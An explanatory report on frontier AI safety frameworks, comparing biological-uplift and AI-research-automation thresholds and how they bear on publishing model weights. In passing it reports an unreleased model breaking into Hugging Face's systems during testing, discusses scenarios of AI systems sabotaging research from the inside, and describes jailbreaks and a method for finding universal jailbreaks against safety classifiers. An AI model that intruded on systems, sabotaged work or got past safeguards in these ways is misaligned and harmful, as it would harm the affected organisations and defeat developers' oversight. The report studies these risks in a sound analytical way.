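# Biological uplift or AI research automation: which threshold is crossed first, and which should govern the release of model weights

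## What the two thresholds measure

In a frontier safety framework, an AI developer names abilities that would make a model dangerous and sets out the precautions it will take once a model has them. A capability threshold is one of these abilities at a specified level. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish frameworks that include a threshold for help with biological weapons (the biological threshold) and another for models that automate AI research or greatly speed it up (the research-automation threshold). Both thresholds bear on whether to publish a model's weights, a decision the developer can make only once for each model.

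### Publishing a model's weights

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, stored as files. Running the model takes only these files, suitable software and enough chips. Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the files, and users send text to its servers and get answers back. In an open-weight release, the developer puts the files online, and anyone can then run the model on their own machines or train it further to change how it behaves.

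Nobody can undo the release of model weights. The developer can take down its own download page, but it cannot reach the copies that other people already hold. Suppose testers find, three months after launch, that a model gives much better help with pathogens than the first tests suggested. If the model is closed, the developer can tighten its filters or withdraw it, but if the weights are public, it can do little more than warn people.

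Publishing a model's weights also removes most of the protections that developers now rely on. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes one set of these protections, known as ASL-3. Classifiers, which are separate language models, check all of the main model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Slower monitors review the traffic afterwards. Anthropic pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, which are prompting tricks that get a model to drop its restrictions, and aims to reinforce the classifiers against a newly found jailbreak within days to weeks. Vetted organisations can get exemptions from the classifiers, which Anthropic can revoke if it suspects misuse.

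All of that runs on the developer's side. Someone who downloads a model gets it without the classifiers, and the developer sees none of the traffic. The other half of ASL-3 protects the weights from theft, which has no purpose once anyone can download them. The download does include the model's trained tendency to refuse, but anyone with the weights can try to train it out.

The biological case is especially exposed to this. Anthropic explains in a May 2025 entry in the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that its scenarios for weapons misuse involve large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, one that works reliably across many requests, was more likely than theft to lead to this situation. Publishing the weights can also lead to it, without a jailbreak or theft.

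### Uplift, and what crossing a threshold does

Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from a model compared with the other tools available to them. A chatbot that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Uplift therefore depends on which tools the model is compared with. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses unlimited access to the tools of 2021 as its baseline. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

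Both baselines are fixed in the past so that they don't rise with each release. If developers instead compared each model with whatever else was on the market, a series of small steps could take the whole field past the danger point without any single model adding much. Comparison with the current market is still used to assess marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow, which Anthropic treats as a separate argument. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report. Normally, approval from the chief executive and one designated officer is enough.

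Companies attach different obligations to crossing a threshold. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. High marks a significant increase in an existing kind of risk, and for biology it requires OpenAI to have safeguards against misuse in place before deploying the model. Critical marks a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. At that level, the obligation begins during development, and OpenAI has committed to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

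Anthropic used to promise that it would not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy and separated what it will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research centre, explains that the resulting commitments differ by threshold. At the biological thresholds, Anthropic commits to keep at least its ASL-3 protections. At the research threshold, it commits to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, which it describes as public targets, not hard commitments.

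### The wording at three companies

The table compares the thresholds. Anthropic appears twice because its wording changed so much. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and its row follows the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

| Framework | Biological threshold, lower tier | Biological threshold, upper tier | Research-automation threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
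| Anthropic, spring 2025 | Significant help to people "with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Substantial uplift to the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes | Lower level: full automation of entry-level AI research work. Upper level: "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" |
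| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significant help to people "with basic technical backgrounds" in making or obtaining, and deploying, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | The model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of novel weapons | The model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or AI progress runs at double its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation |
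| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats | Critical: an expert could develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or the model, connected to equipment, could complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle with no human intervention | High: like giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", against a 2024 baseline. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
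| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Uplift to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | No separate tier | Acceleration: use of the model has sped AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. Automation: the model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost |

In the lower biological tier, OpenAI uses "novice" to mean anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate science or engineering degree. Between 2025 and 2026, Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from this tier but otherwise kept the concept the same.

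Anthropic has changed its definition of the upper tier, now called CB-2, more than that of the lower tier, CB-1. In March 2025 the upper tier concerned state programmes. ConductAtlas, which tracks company documents, records in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that a later wording concerned help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and that Anthropic replaced this in May 2026 with a test of whether a model can substitute for an expert. The hypothetical team now has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, but lacks one of the few hundred people in the world who could take a new agent from design to dissemination. A model crosses CB-2 if it can substitute for that person.

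### Two bars that differ in kind

The biological threshold is crossed when a model enables someone with a science degree to do something they could not do without it. In principle, an experimenter can test this directly by giving some novices the model and others only a search engine, then comparing what they accomplish.

Most forms of the research threshold are claims about an organisation. Whether the pace of AI progress has doubled depends on the model, the company's chips and staff, and whether other sources of progress are running out. The same weights would not double the pace in a university department with a small computing budget. Only the developer sees most of the relevant data, and a change of pace takes time to show. Anthropic's comparison with past progress uses periods of at least three model generations. The alternative tests, in which a model could replace a company's whole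 research staff or do the work of any one team, are closer to describing the model itself, but they still use a leading company's staff as the standard.

The research thresholds also differ considerably. OpenAI's High level concerns an input to research, the help each researcher gets, while Anthropic's threshold concerns the output, the speed at which AI as a whole improves. Anthropic warns that doubling the input does not necessarily double the output. Even if every researcher had an assistant, a laboratory might wait just as long for its experiments to finish. A model could therefore pass OpenAI's High level comfortably while remaining far below Anthropic's threshold, so any claim that a model has reached "the research threshold" needs to specify which company's threshold it means.

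The two thresholds also differ in where the harm would arise. In biology, the danger comes from outsiders who get hold of the model. Anthropic wrote that its scenarios for the lower research level it used in 2025 generally did not depend on stolen weights, and involved AI systems sabotaging its work from the inside. OpenAI's worry at the Critical level is that new capabilities would arrive faster than its oversight could handle. Publishing the weights does not obviously create either of these last two dangers, which is one reason the two thresholds may not deserve the same role in decisions about release.

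### How Anthropic's research threshold changed

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had a threshold for models able to replicate and adapt on their own but none for AI research. In October 2024 the company added a research threshold for systems that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 it split that threshold into a lower level, called AI R&D-4, for full automation of entry-level AI research, and an upper level for a dramatic acceleration of progress (Anthropic, 2026).

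In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the lower level, but added that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0, the general rewrite, replaced the job-based test with one based on pace: AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either doubled progress or doubled productivity among researchers. Version 3.1, in April, specified doubled progress in aggregate AI capabilities.

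Doubling the rate of progress is a higher bar than it sounds, because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, training compute grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective scale grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, so the factor becomes 9² = 81 rather than 18. By the same arithmetic, OpenAI's Critical level, a fivefold pace, would mean a factor of 9⁵, or about 59,000, though OpenAI counts in model generations and does not use this measure.

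Version 3.4, in July 2026, addressed a harder case, in which a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress but AI tools make up the difference. The tools have doubled the speed of progress compared with a world without them, yet the observed pace is unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway process in which AI improves AI ever faster, and a steady trend held up by AI tools might stay steady. To meet the threshold, progress must now be twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic saw before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

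Only the biology threshold is counterfactual. Uplift is, by definition, what a person could do with the model that they could not do without it. Anthropic considered the equivalent test for AI research and rejected it.

This history partly supports the suspicion that Anthropic raised the bar just as its models were reaching it. The 2025 policy had an early threshold at the level of a junior researcher, and the 2026 policy has no research threshold that low. Anthropic concedes that it "may be sensible" to add earlier thresholds with lighter requirements. However, the new policy still addresses the worry about sabotage that went with AI R&D-4, through a separate threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings that applies as soon as such sabotage is plausible. The higher bar also did not keep Anthropic below it for long, since the company declared it met in November 2026. The better-supported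 complaint is Anthropic's own, that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Its definition needed two rounds of repair in five months, which makes it a weak basis for a release decision.

OpenAI's definitions may also change soon. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 18 August, announced that the company would "evolve" its framework to cover safeguards throughout training as well as at deployment. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported this as a rewrite, prompted partly by an unreleased model that had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during testing. The August announcement gave no new definitions and no publication date for the new framework, and OpenAI appears not to have published it by early December 2026, so this report uses the April 2025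 wording.

### Reached, treated as reached, not ruled out

Developers rarely know for certain whether a model has reached a threshold. Tests for dangerous abilities are imperfect, and their results take longest to interpret when a model is close to the threshold. Companies have responded by applying a threshold's safeguards as a precaution when they cannot rule out that a model has reached it.

The standard example is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 under ASL-3. The model had clearly outperformed its predecessor on some weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers told the company that it behaved unlike anything they had tried before. But Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating whether the model needed the ASL-3 safeguards and might return to the lighter standard. Since October 2024, its policy had required the company to show that a model was sufficiently far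 from a threshold, so doubt was a reason to apply stronger safeguards.

Three phrases that press reports often confuse therefore mean different things. "Not ruled out" describes the evidence, "treated as reached" describes what the company is doing, and "reached" is a finding about the model. One OpenAI model, Astra, went through all three in under a month, though for hacking ability rather than for either of the thresholds discussed here. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and that it was already imposing stricter controls and pausing internal work that did not meet them. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level.

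A company can find it hard to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold and still judge that it has not, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6. So the safeguards of May 2025 prove only that Anthropic could not rule out the possibility that Claude Opus 4 could help a science graduate make a weapon.

With a closed model, the developer can easily reverse this caution by switching off the extra classifiers if later tests show that the model is below the threshold. But it can't recall published weights if the model turns out to be above the threshold, so "not ruled out" ought to weigh more heavily in decisions about releasing weights than in decisions about ordinary deployment.

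Under the July 2026 wording of its research threshold, Anthropic can declare the threshold met based on a doubling that it observes "or expects". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic did so, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, while calling the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both judgments can be true, since one is about a model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. A rule that kept weights private beyond the research threshold would have to specify which judgment it meant.

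## The order in which developers declared thresholds reached

Biology was the first threshold that Anthropic and OpenAI acted on. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. The equivalent decision came two months later, in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). (A system card is the report on tests and safeguards that a company publishes with a new model.)

Cybersecurity was next, with OpenAI first treating a model as High in February 2026. By July, all three models in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) were rated High in both biology and cybersecurity. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that one model had reached Critical in cybersecurity. None of these models reached even the lower of OpenAI's two research levels. Anthropic's research threshold came last, in November 2026, about eighteen months after Claude Opus 4.

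Anthropic has offered its strongest model in two versions since June 2026, when it published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable is for everyone and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, some of which are lifted in Mythos, the version for vetted users. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the November release described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

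| Date | Company | Model | Biology | AI research | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Lower tier not ruled out, safeguards applied | Not part of the decision | Not part of the decision |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | CB-1 treated as reached; CB-2 judged not crossed, but "near the border" | Judged not reached | Assessed separately from the policy's thresholds |
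| November 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Strong safeguards kept on Fable | Model judged below the threshold; a day later the company declared it met, on expected progress | Strong safeguards kept on Fable |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High | No improvement on the relevant tests | Below High |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Treated as High | Below High | Treated as High, below Critical |
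| September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Treated as High, below Critical | Below High | Critical |

### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had largely made this decision before it had test results for the model. It had judged the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below the biological threshold for release under ordinary protections. But that model had improved somewhat on proxy tasks for weapons work, and Anthropic expected later models to be near or over the threshold soon. It decided to apply the stronger safeguards to its next top model even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. It wanted the safeguards in place before they were needed, and it wanted to start early because it expected to have to revise them.

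Test results gave Anthropic a second reason. The most telling comparison was with a sister model, Claude Sonnet 4. Both models improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Opus 4 did better on tasks that involve acquiring a virus, responded more worryingly when experts probed it for dangerous help, and was more capable with tools and long tasks. Sonnet 4 did not approach the threshold, so Anthropic was not applying the label automatically to every new model.

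Anthropic described its decision in two ways. In one account, it could not rule out that Opus 4 needed the safeguards, and its policy required them in that case. In the other, the policy allowed it to apply a higher standard than it was sure the model needed, and it chose to do so. May 2025 marks when its tests could no longer rule out the need for the safeguards under the first account, and when the safeguards were ready under the second. Both accounts are probably true, and Anthropic did not claim in either to have proved that the model needed the safeguards.

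### The decision on ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025, belonged to the same family as OpenAI's earlier model o3 and added the ability to browse the web, carry out multi-step research and run code. OpenAI treated the agent as High, its level for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, although it wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do so.

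OpenAI made the decision because small gains had accumulated. It already considered its earlier models "on the cusp" of High, and the agent was slightly better. Each recent gain looked minor alone, but OpenAI reasoned that several together could carry a model over the threshold without any one of them appearing to do so. The same worry leads companies to measure uplift against a baseline fixed in the past.

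The underlying evidence was mixed. The agent did no better than older models in a virology troubleshooting test. It beat them all in a test of laboratory protocols, but still scored below the median expert. Specialists from Signature Science, which works on national security in the life sciences, found that the agent could summarise published work on new threats but gave no significant help in designing a feasible one.

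SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested a version of the agent with its refusals removed. The agent was about as good as o3 on tasks where looking things up made little difference, and better on tasks where it helped. SecureBio picked ten questions that required a thorough literature search and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Two virologists also found that they could combine background, experimental design and practical help in a single request more effectively than with earlier models.

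Seven other experts spent three to five hours each with an unrestricted version. They saw substantial potential for uplift, but mostly for graduate students and researchers moving in from other fields, who already had laboratory experience. Someone with an undergraduate's knowledge would still need practical skills and judgment. The agent still made mistakes that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars.

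The High threshold is about novices, but the strongest evidence OpenAI had in July 2025 concerned people with more training. OpenAI had partly anticipated this mismatch. Its analysis of possible attacks included a second route, in which the model helps experts make known agents, and the company built safeguards against that route too, although the High threshold does not mention it.

OpenAI took no such precaution in the other two areas. The agent performed about as well as o3 at hacking, which left it below the High threshold, and it showed no improvement on software engineering and AI research tasks. There was little basis for arguing that small gains were adding up in these areas.

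Like Anthropic, OpenAI had prepared in advance. It later said that in June 2025 it had published the steps it was taking because its models were approaching the High threshold in biology.

### How the biological label carried over to later models

More than a year later, OpenAI was still applying its High label for biology as a precaution. GPT-6 Astra scored above the company's indicative level on three of four tests for this lower tier, though OpenAI thought two of those might have become too easy to be informative. It "precautionarily" classified the model as High and added that further studies of people working in laboratories might change the conclusion. By July 2026, OpenAI had also applied the label to GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than that family's flagship, Sol.

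In June 2026, Anthropic still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the lower biological tier, CB-1, and treated Claude Mythos 5 as having passed. In September, Anthropic wrote that it judged Claude Mythos 5.1 to have CB-1 capabilities. That judgment, which came sixteen months after the safeguards, is the closest thing to a finding on this tier in either company's statements.

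The entries in the biology column partly depend on one another. In June, Anthropic said it would apply the CB-1 label to Mythos 5 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". It cited the results of expert testing and a planning exercise, and the model's strong performance compared with earlier models for which it had not ruled out CB-1. Each precautionary label therefore becomes part of the case for the next, so counting the labels makes the evidence look broader than it is.

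Anthropic also has little reason to settle whether a model has really crossed a threshold once the necessary safeguards are in place. It wrote that it may then go into less detail on the question, because the answer matters less to its overall assessment of risk. This is sensible for a company that controls access to its model, but less helpful to anyone deciding whether to publish weights, since publishing them removes the safeguards that made the question less important.

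### The upper biological tier

In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was below the CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". In a planning exercise, general biologists using the model did better overall than specialists using it, and experts reported that it supplied work they would otherwise have taken to a consultant. But the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it carried out plans containing flaws it had already identified.

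Anthropic increased its precautions for novel weapons without declaring the threshold reached, so a table of declarations would not show the change. It thought the model might now be able to replace a world-class expert "in a few areas", and it gave Fable 5 new classifiers that block frontier biological research and pass the user to an older model.

Anthropic acknowledged in June that it thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. It also thought that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to those capabilities, for example by stealing the weights, though it did not believe that any such state was making this a priority. If Anthropic published the weights, attackers could get them without theft. On this evidence, publishing a model's weights can be dangerous even if the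 model is below CB-2.

In September, Anthropic reached the same verdict, "with some uncertainty", for Mythos 5.1. OpenAI seemed more confident about Astra. The model did not exceed OpenAI's indicative level for Critical on any of four biological design tests, and OpenAI saw no need to treat it as Critical. But OpenAI had begun to prepare for that level. It was working out four attack scenarios and had brought together 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists for two days to discuss them.

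### Cybersecurity overtook both

OpenAI's models reached the High threshold for biology in July 2025 and stayed there. They first reached High for hacking in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex, but by September Astra had reached the higher Critical threshold.

One reason is that a company can prove a model's hacking ability in a way that it cannot prove a model's ability to help with a weapon. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find and exploit unknown flaws. Staff supervised for safety but offered no ideas. After 29 hours, the model had a working attack. The target turned out to lack some of the official release's protections, so OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra needed less than 12 hours to produce a working attack on the core of a hardened operating system.

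Developers can test whether an exploit works by running it, but nobody can responsibly carry out the equivalent experiment in biology. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not check before launch whether Mythos 5's biological designs would work. OpenAI changed its assessment of the hacking threshold from "not ruled out" to "reached" in under a month, but after fourteen months it had not done so for biology.

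Testers differed on the cyber finding. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, saw it successfully attack browsers, phones and cloud databases, but not a fully hardened target. OpenAI also relied on results from its own experts, which did include hardened targets.

Anthropic's system card covers cybersecurity outside the part on its policy's thresholds, so Anthropic has made no matching declaration. But it restricted access more over hacking than it had over biology in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 to the public with classifiers. In April 2026, it decided that the increase in capabilities in Claude Mythos Preview was too large for general release, and gave the model only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work.

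### What the order is evidence of

The order of the declarations is weak evidence that models learned to help with biological weapons before they learned to do AI research, mainly because the thresholds differ so much in difficulty. Helping a science graduate with a known agent is a much lower threshold than replacing a whole research staff or doubling the pace of progress. A model could be better at research than at advising on weapons and still reach the biological threshold first. Even so, the biological capability may well have come first for the lower biological tier.

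Biology no longer leads when the research threshold is compared with the upper biological tier, CB-2, which is closer to it in difficulty. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic judged that its newest model fell short of CB-2, and ten weeks later it declared its research threshold met. However, Anthropic based that declaration on expected progress and said its newest model was still below the research threshold, so the order has not reversed. Mowshowitz (2026) disputes that account in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". "Autonomy Threat Model 2" is Anthropic's name for the risks from automated research.

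OpenAI's record is better evidence of a real difference in ability. Its lower research level, High, requires only something like a good assistant for every researcher. That is much closer in difficulty to the lower biological level, and OpenAI repeatedly found that its models fell short of the research level. Still, nobody has shown that High in one area is as hard to reach as High in another.

The companies also required different amounts of evidence for the two thresholds. In biology, Anthropic and OpenAI both acted without being sure that the threshold had been reached. In February 2026, despite growing doubts about its old research threshold, AI R&D-4, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. If Anthropic had treated that doubt as it treated the doubt about Opus 4, the research entry would date from February 2026 rather than November. Biology would still come first,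 but by nine months, half the actual gap. Greater caution in biology can therefore explain a good part of the delay, but not why biology came first.

OpenAI also took a precautionary approach to hacking in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra was at Critical. It said that it was following the same principle as in June 2025. In biology, both companies had safeguards built or well under way before they applied the label, but OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra one night and announced it the next day, while it was still putting stricter controls in place. Readiness looks more like a possible factor in the upper biological tier, which Anthropic judged not crossed while its protections against that threat were still "under active development", though this timing doesn't prove that unfinished safeguards influenced the verdict.

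Commercial cost is harder to assess, because companies have no reason to admit to it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological safeguards were fairly cheap, and few customers would notice them. Anthropic expected its first classifiers to need only moderate extra computing and to block legitimate requests in a narrow range of traffic. OpenAI accepted more false alarms, saying it wanted to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, about a third of what its main monitor for ChatGPT agent flagged was acceptable.

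A label that requires so little of a developer is easy to apply on weak evidence. But developers also apply labels that burden them, as OpenAI did when it declared Astra Critical. It delayed parts of that model's development and release while it strengthened the protections, and it warned customers that the new checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. OpenAI made the declaration after another of its models had broken into Hugging Face, when it was under pressure to look careful and already had working exploits. The burden of a label probably matters more where the evidence leaves room for argument, as it does in biology and AI research.

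For a closed model, the biological label can make a release easier. Anthropic wrote that it had favoured broad coverage over precision in Fable 5's classifiers so that it could launch the model sooner. It could block too much at first and refine the classifiers later. A developer that publishes weights has no classifiers to refine, and the same label would count against the whole release. How readily both companies applied the label in 2025 is therefore a poor guide to how readily a developer would apply it if that meant keeping the weights private.

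## Precautions against faster AI research before any threshold was declared

No developer held back a model under a declared threshold for research automation until November 2026, but when Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on sale on 9 June, it included safeguards against using the model to build other companies' frontier models. In the system card that described these safeguards, Anthropic found that the underlying model, Mythos 5, did not meet the company's research automation threshold. The model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, and the company saw no sustained doubling in its own pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

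### The safeguards in Claude Fable 5

The safeguards cover what Anthropic calls frontier LLM development, meaning building the most capable language models. Its examples are pipelines for pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text), the infrastructure that spreads a training run over many machines, and the design of machine learning chips. Anthropic wrote that the safeguards should not affect the vast majority of AI development and research.

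Anthropic has since replaced the first version, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces its description. When the system detected a request of this kind, Fable 5 gave a worse answer without telling the user. Anthropic said it could do this by altering the prompt, adding steering vectors (numbers that push the model's internal state in a chosen direction), or using parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training a small number of parameters. Early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly in a way that looked like distress, but Anthropic found no increase in such failures in the version it launched.

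Anthropic estimated that these interventions would affect about 0.03% of traffic, most of it from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Its launch announcement didn't mention them, listing only the safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). In those areas, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handled the request instead, and the user was told about the switch.

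Researchers found the passage in the 319-page system card within hours, and many were furious. Anthropic announced a change the next day and revised the card on 11 June. Its apps now also send requests about frontier development to Opus and show a notice. Companies that connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal with a reason, and can choose to have Opus answer instead.

Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog Anthropic's explanation for keeping the safeguard secret. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to be robust against users who reword a request until the warning stops appearing. It could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release the model sooner, with very few false positives.

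Attackers can probe visible safeguards to find ways around them. The UK AI Security Institute had recently published a method that finds universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers by adjusting prompts according to whether the classifiers flag them. But as *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out, the same argument would seem to favour hidden safeguards for biology and hacking, where Anthropic used visible ones from the start. Perhaps Anthropic had more experience in those areas. It had been running biological classifiers for a year, and its explanation suggests that it did not have an equally robust one for AI development ready in time.

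An Anthropic spokesperson warned that making the safeguards visible might lead to more false positives while the company refined the classifiers, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. One user described being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking doubtful mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. Anthropic's revised description of the safeguards gives no new estimate of the traffic affected, so the 0.03% figure applies only to the earlier version, which Anthropic replaced within days.

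### Why Anthropic restricted a model below its threshold

Anthropic said it worried about speeding up other companies that were building systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already forbade customers to develop competing models with Claude. But a classifier also works on customers who ignore the terms, and those most willing to do so were the ones Anthropic least wanted to help.

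That worry first appeared in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026). The report assessed four kinds of catastrophic risk, including automated research, which Anthropic rated "very low" because it thought its best model was far from able to fully automate the work. The report discussed acceleration separately, in a chapter on issues common to all four risks. The Fable 5 safeguards came from that chapter, so they did not depend on the research threshold.

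A model far below Anthropic's AI research threshold can still cause the harm that the June safeguards address, because it only has to make another developer faster than that developer would have been without it. A company that has never run a very large training job might gain a great deal from a model that gives Anthropic's own engineers modest help. Biological uplift involves the same kind of comparison, between what a novice can do with the model and without it. Anthropic's research threshold does not depend on such a comparison, but Anthropic's reason for the June safeguards implicitly did.

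In the original system card, Anthropic also justified the safeguards by citing "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development", a phrase it left out of the revised description. A model can speed up research without doubling the pace of progress, so the phrase is consistent with the verdict that the threshold had not been crossed. But it suggests that Anthropic thought the effect was already large enough to act on.

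### The charge of protecting a lead

Critics explained it more simply, saying that Anthropic wanted to hold back its competitors. Anthropic helped their case by calling the first version "competitive use safeguards" in a section heading of the system card.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, asked in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* why Anthropic had no classifier that openly moved frontier training requests to a weaker model if it considered such training a hazard like hacking or biology. The odd treatment of this one area made the measure look to him much more like protection of a competitive position. He gave Anthropic credit when it adopted such a classifier, but thought the change did not fully repair the lost trust.

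Goldman collected other objections that would apply to a visible safeguard as well. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its best model for frontier research. He argued that the frontier would therefore keep advancing while the imbalance of power grew. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, thought that concentrating these abilities in a few hands would slow science and be bad for humanity overall. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, said the episode strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype that justifies monopolistic behaviour.

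Several safety researchers complained that they could not tell whether the safeguards would affect them, and they hesitated to use Fable 5 at all. Research on making models safer during pretraining, or on how models work internally, can look much like frontier development.

Anthropic apologised for keeping the restriction secret, which it called "the wrong tradeoff", but kept the restriction itself. Willison thought the company should have dropped it entirely.

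Safety and commercial motives are hard to tell apart here because both lead to the same restriction. Anthropic had published its worry about acceleration four months before it released Fable 5, which counts against the idea that it invented the worry as cover. But if its only concern were weak safeguards at other developers, it would probably have offered some exemption to those with strong ones. Anthropic was setting up a programme to give vetted users the biology abilities that Fable 5 withholds. It described nothing similar for model development, so a rival with safeguards as good as Anthropic's would face the same restriction as a careless one. Both motives probably played a part. The more commercial the motive was, the weaker the June safeguards are as evidence that Anthropic saw research automation as a danger.

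### The 14-day wait and the training delay

Howard had objected that Anthropic's own research was exempt. In November, Anthropic put a small limit on that too.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. On 30 November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed principles for legislation and announced steps the company was taking on its own.

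One of the principles is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to make future models more capable. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version "as an experiment". Its wait starts when training ends and applies only to models that advance the frontier. During the wait, staff may not use the new model for capabilities research, but they may use it for safety research and keep using its predecessor for everything.

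Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the main reasons were to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably its aims match what its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted the delay. The delay is a general precaution, and only the 14-day wait is aimed specifically at automated research.

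Amodei announced both steps twenty days after Anthropic declared in a filing that the research threshold had been met. Anthropic may have decided on the delay before the filing, since pretraining had been due to start in November. But of the measures described here, only the Fable 5 safeguards clearly came before the filing.

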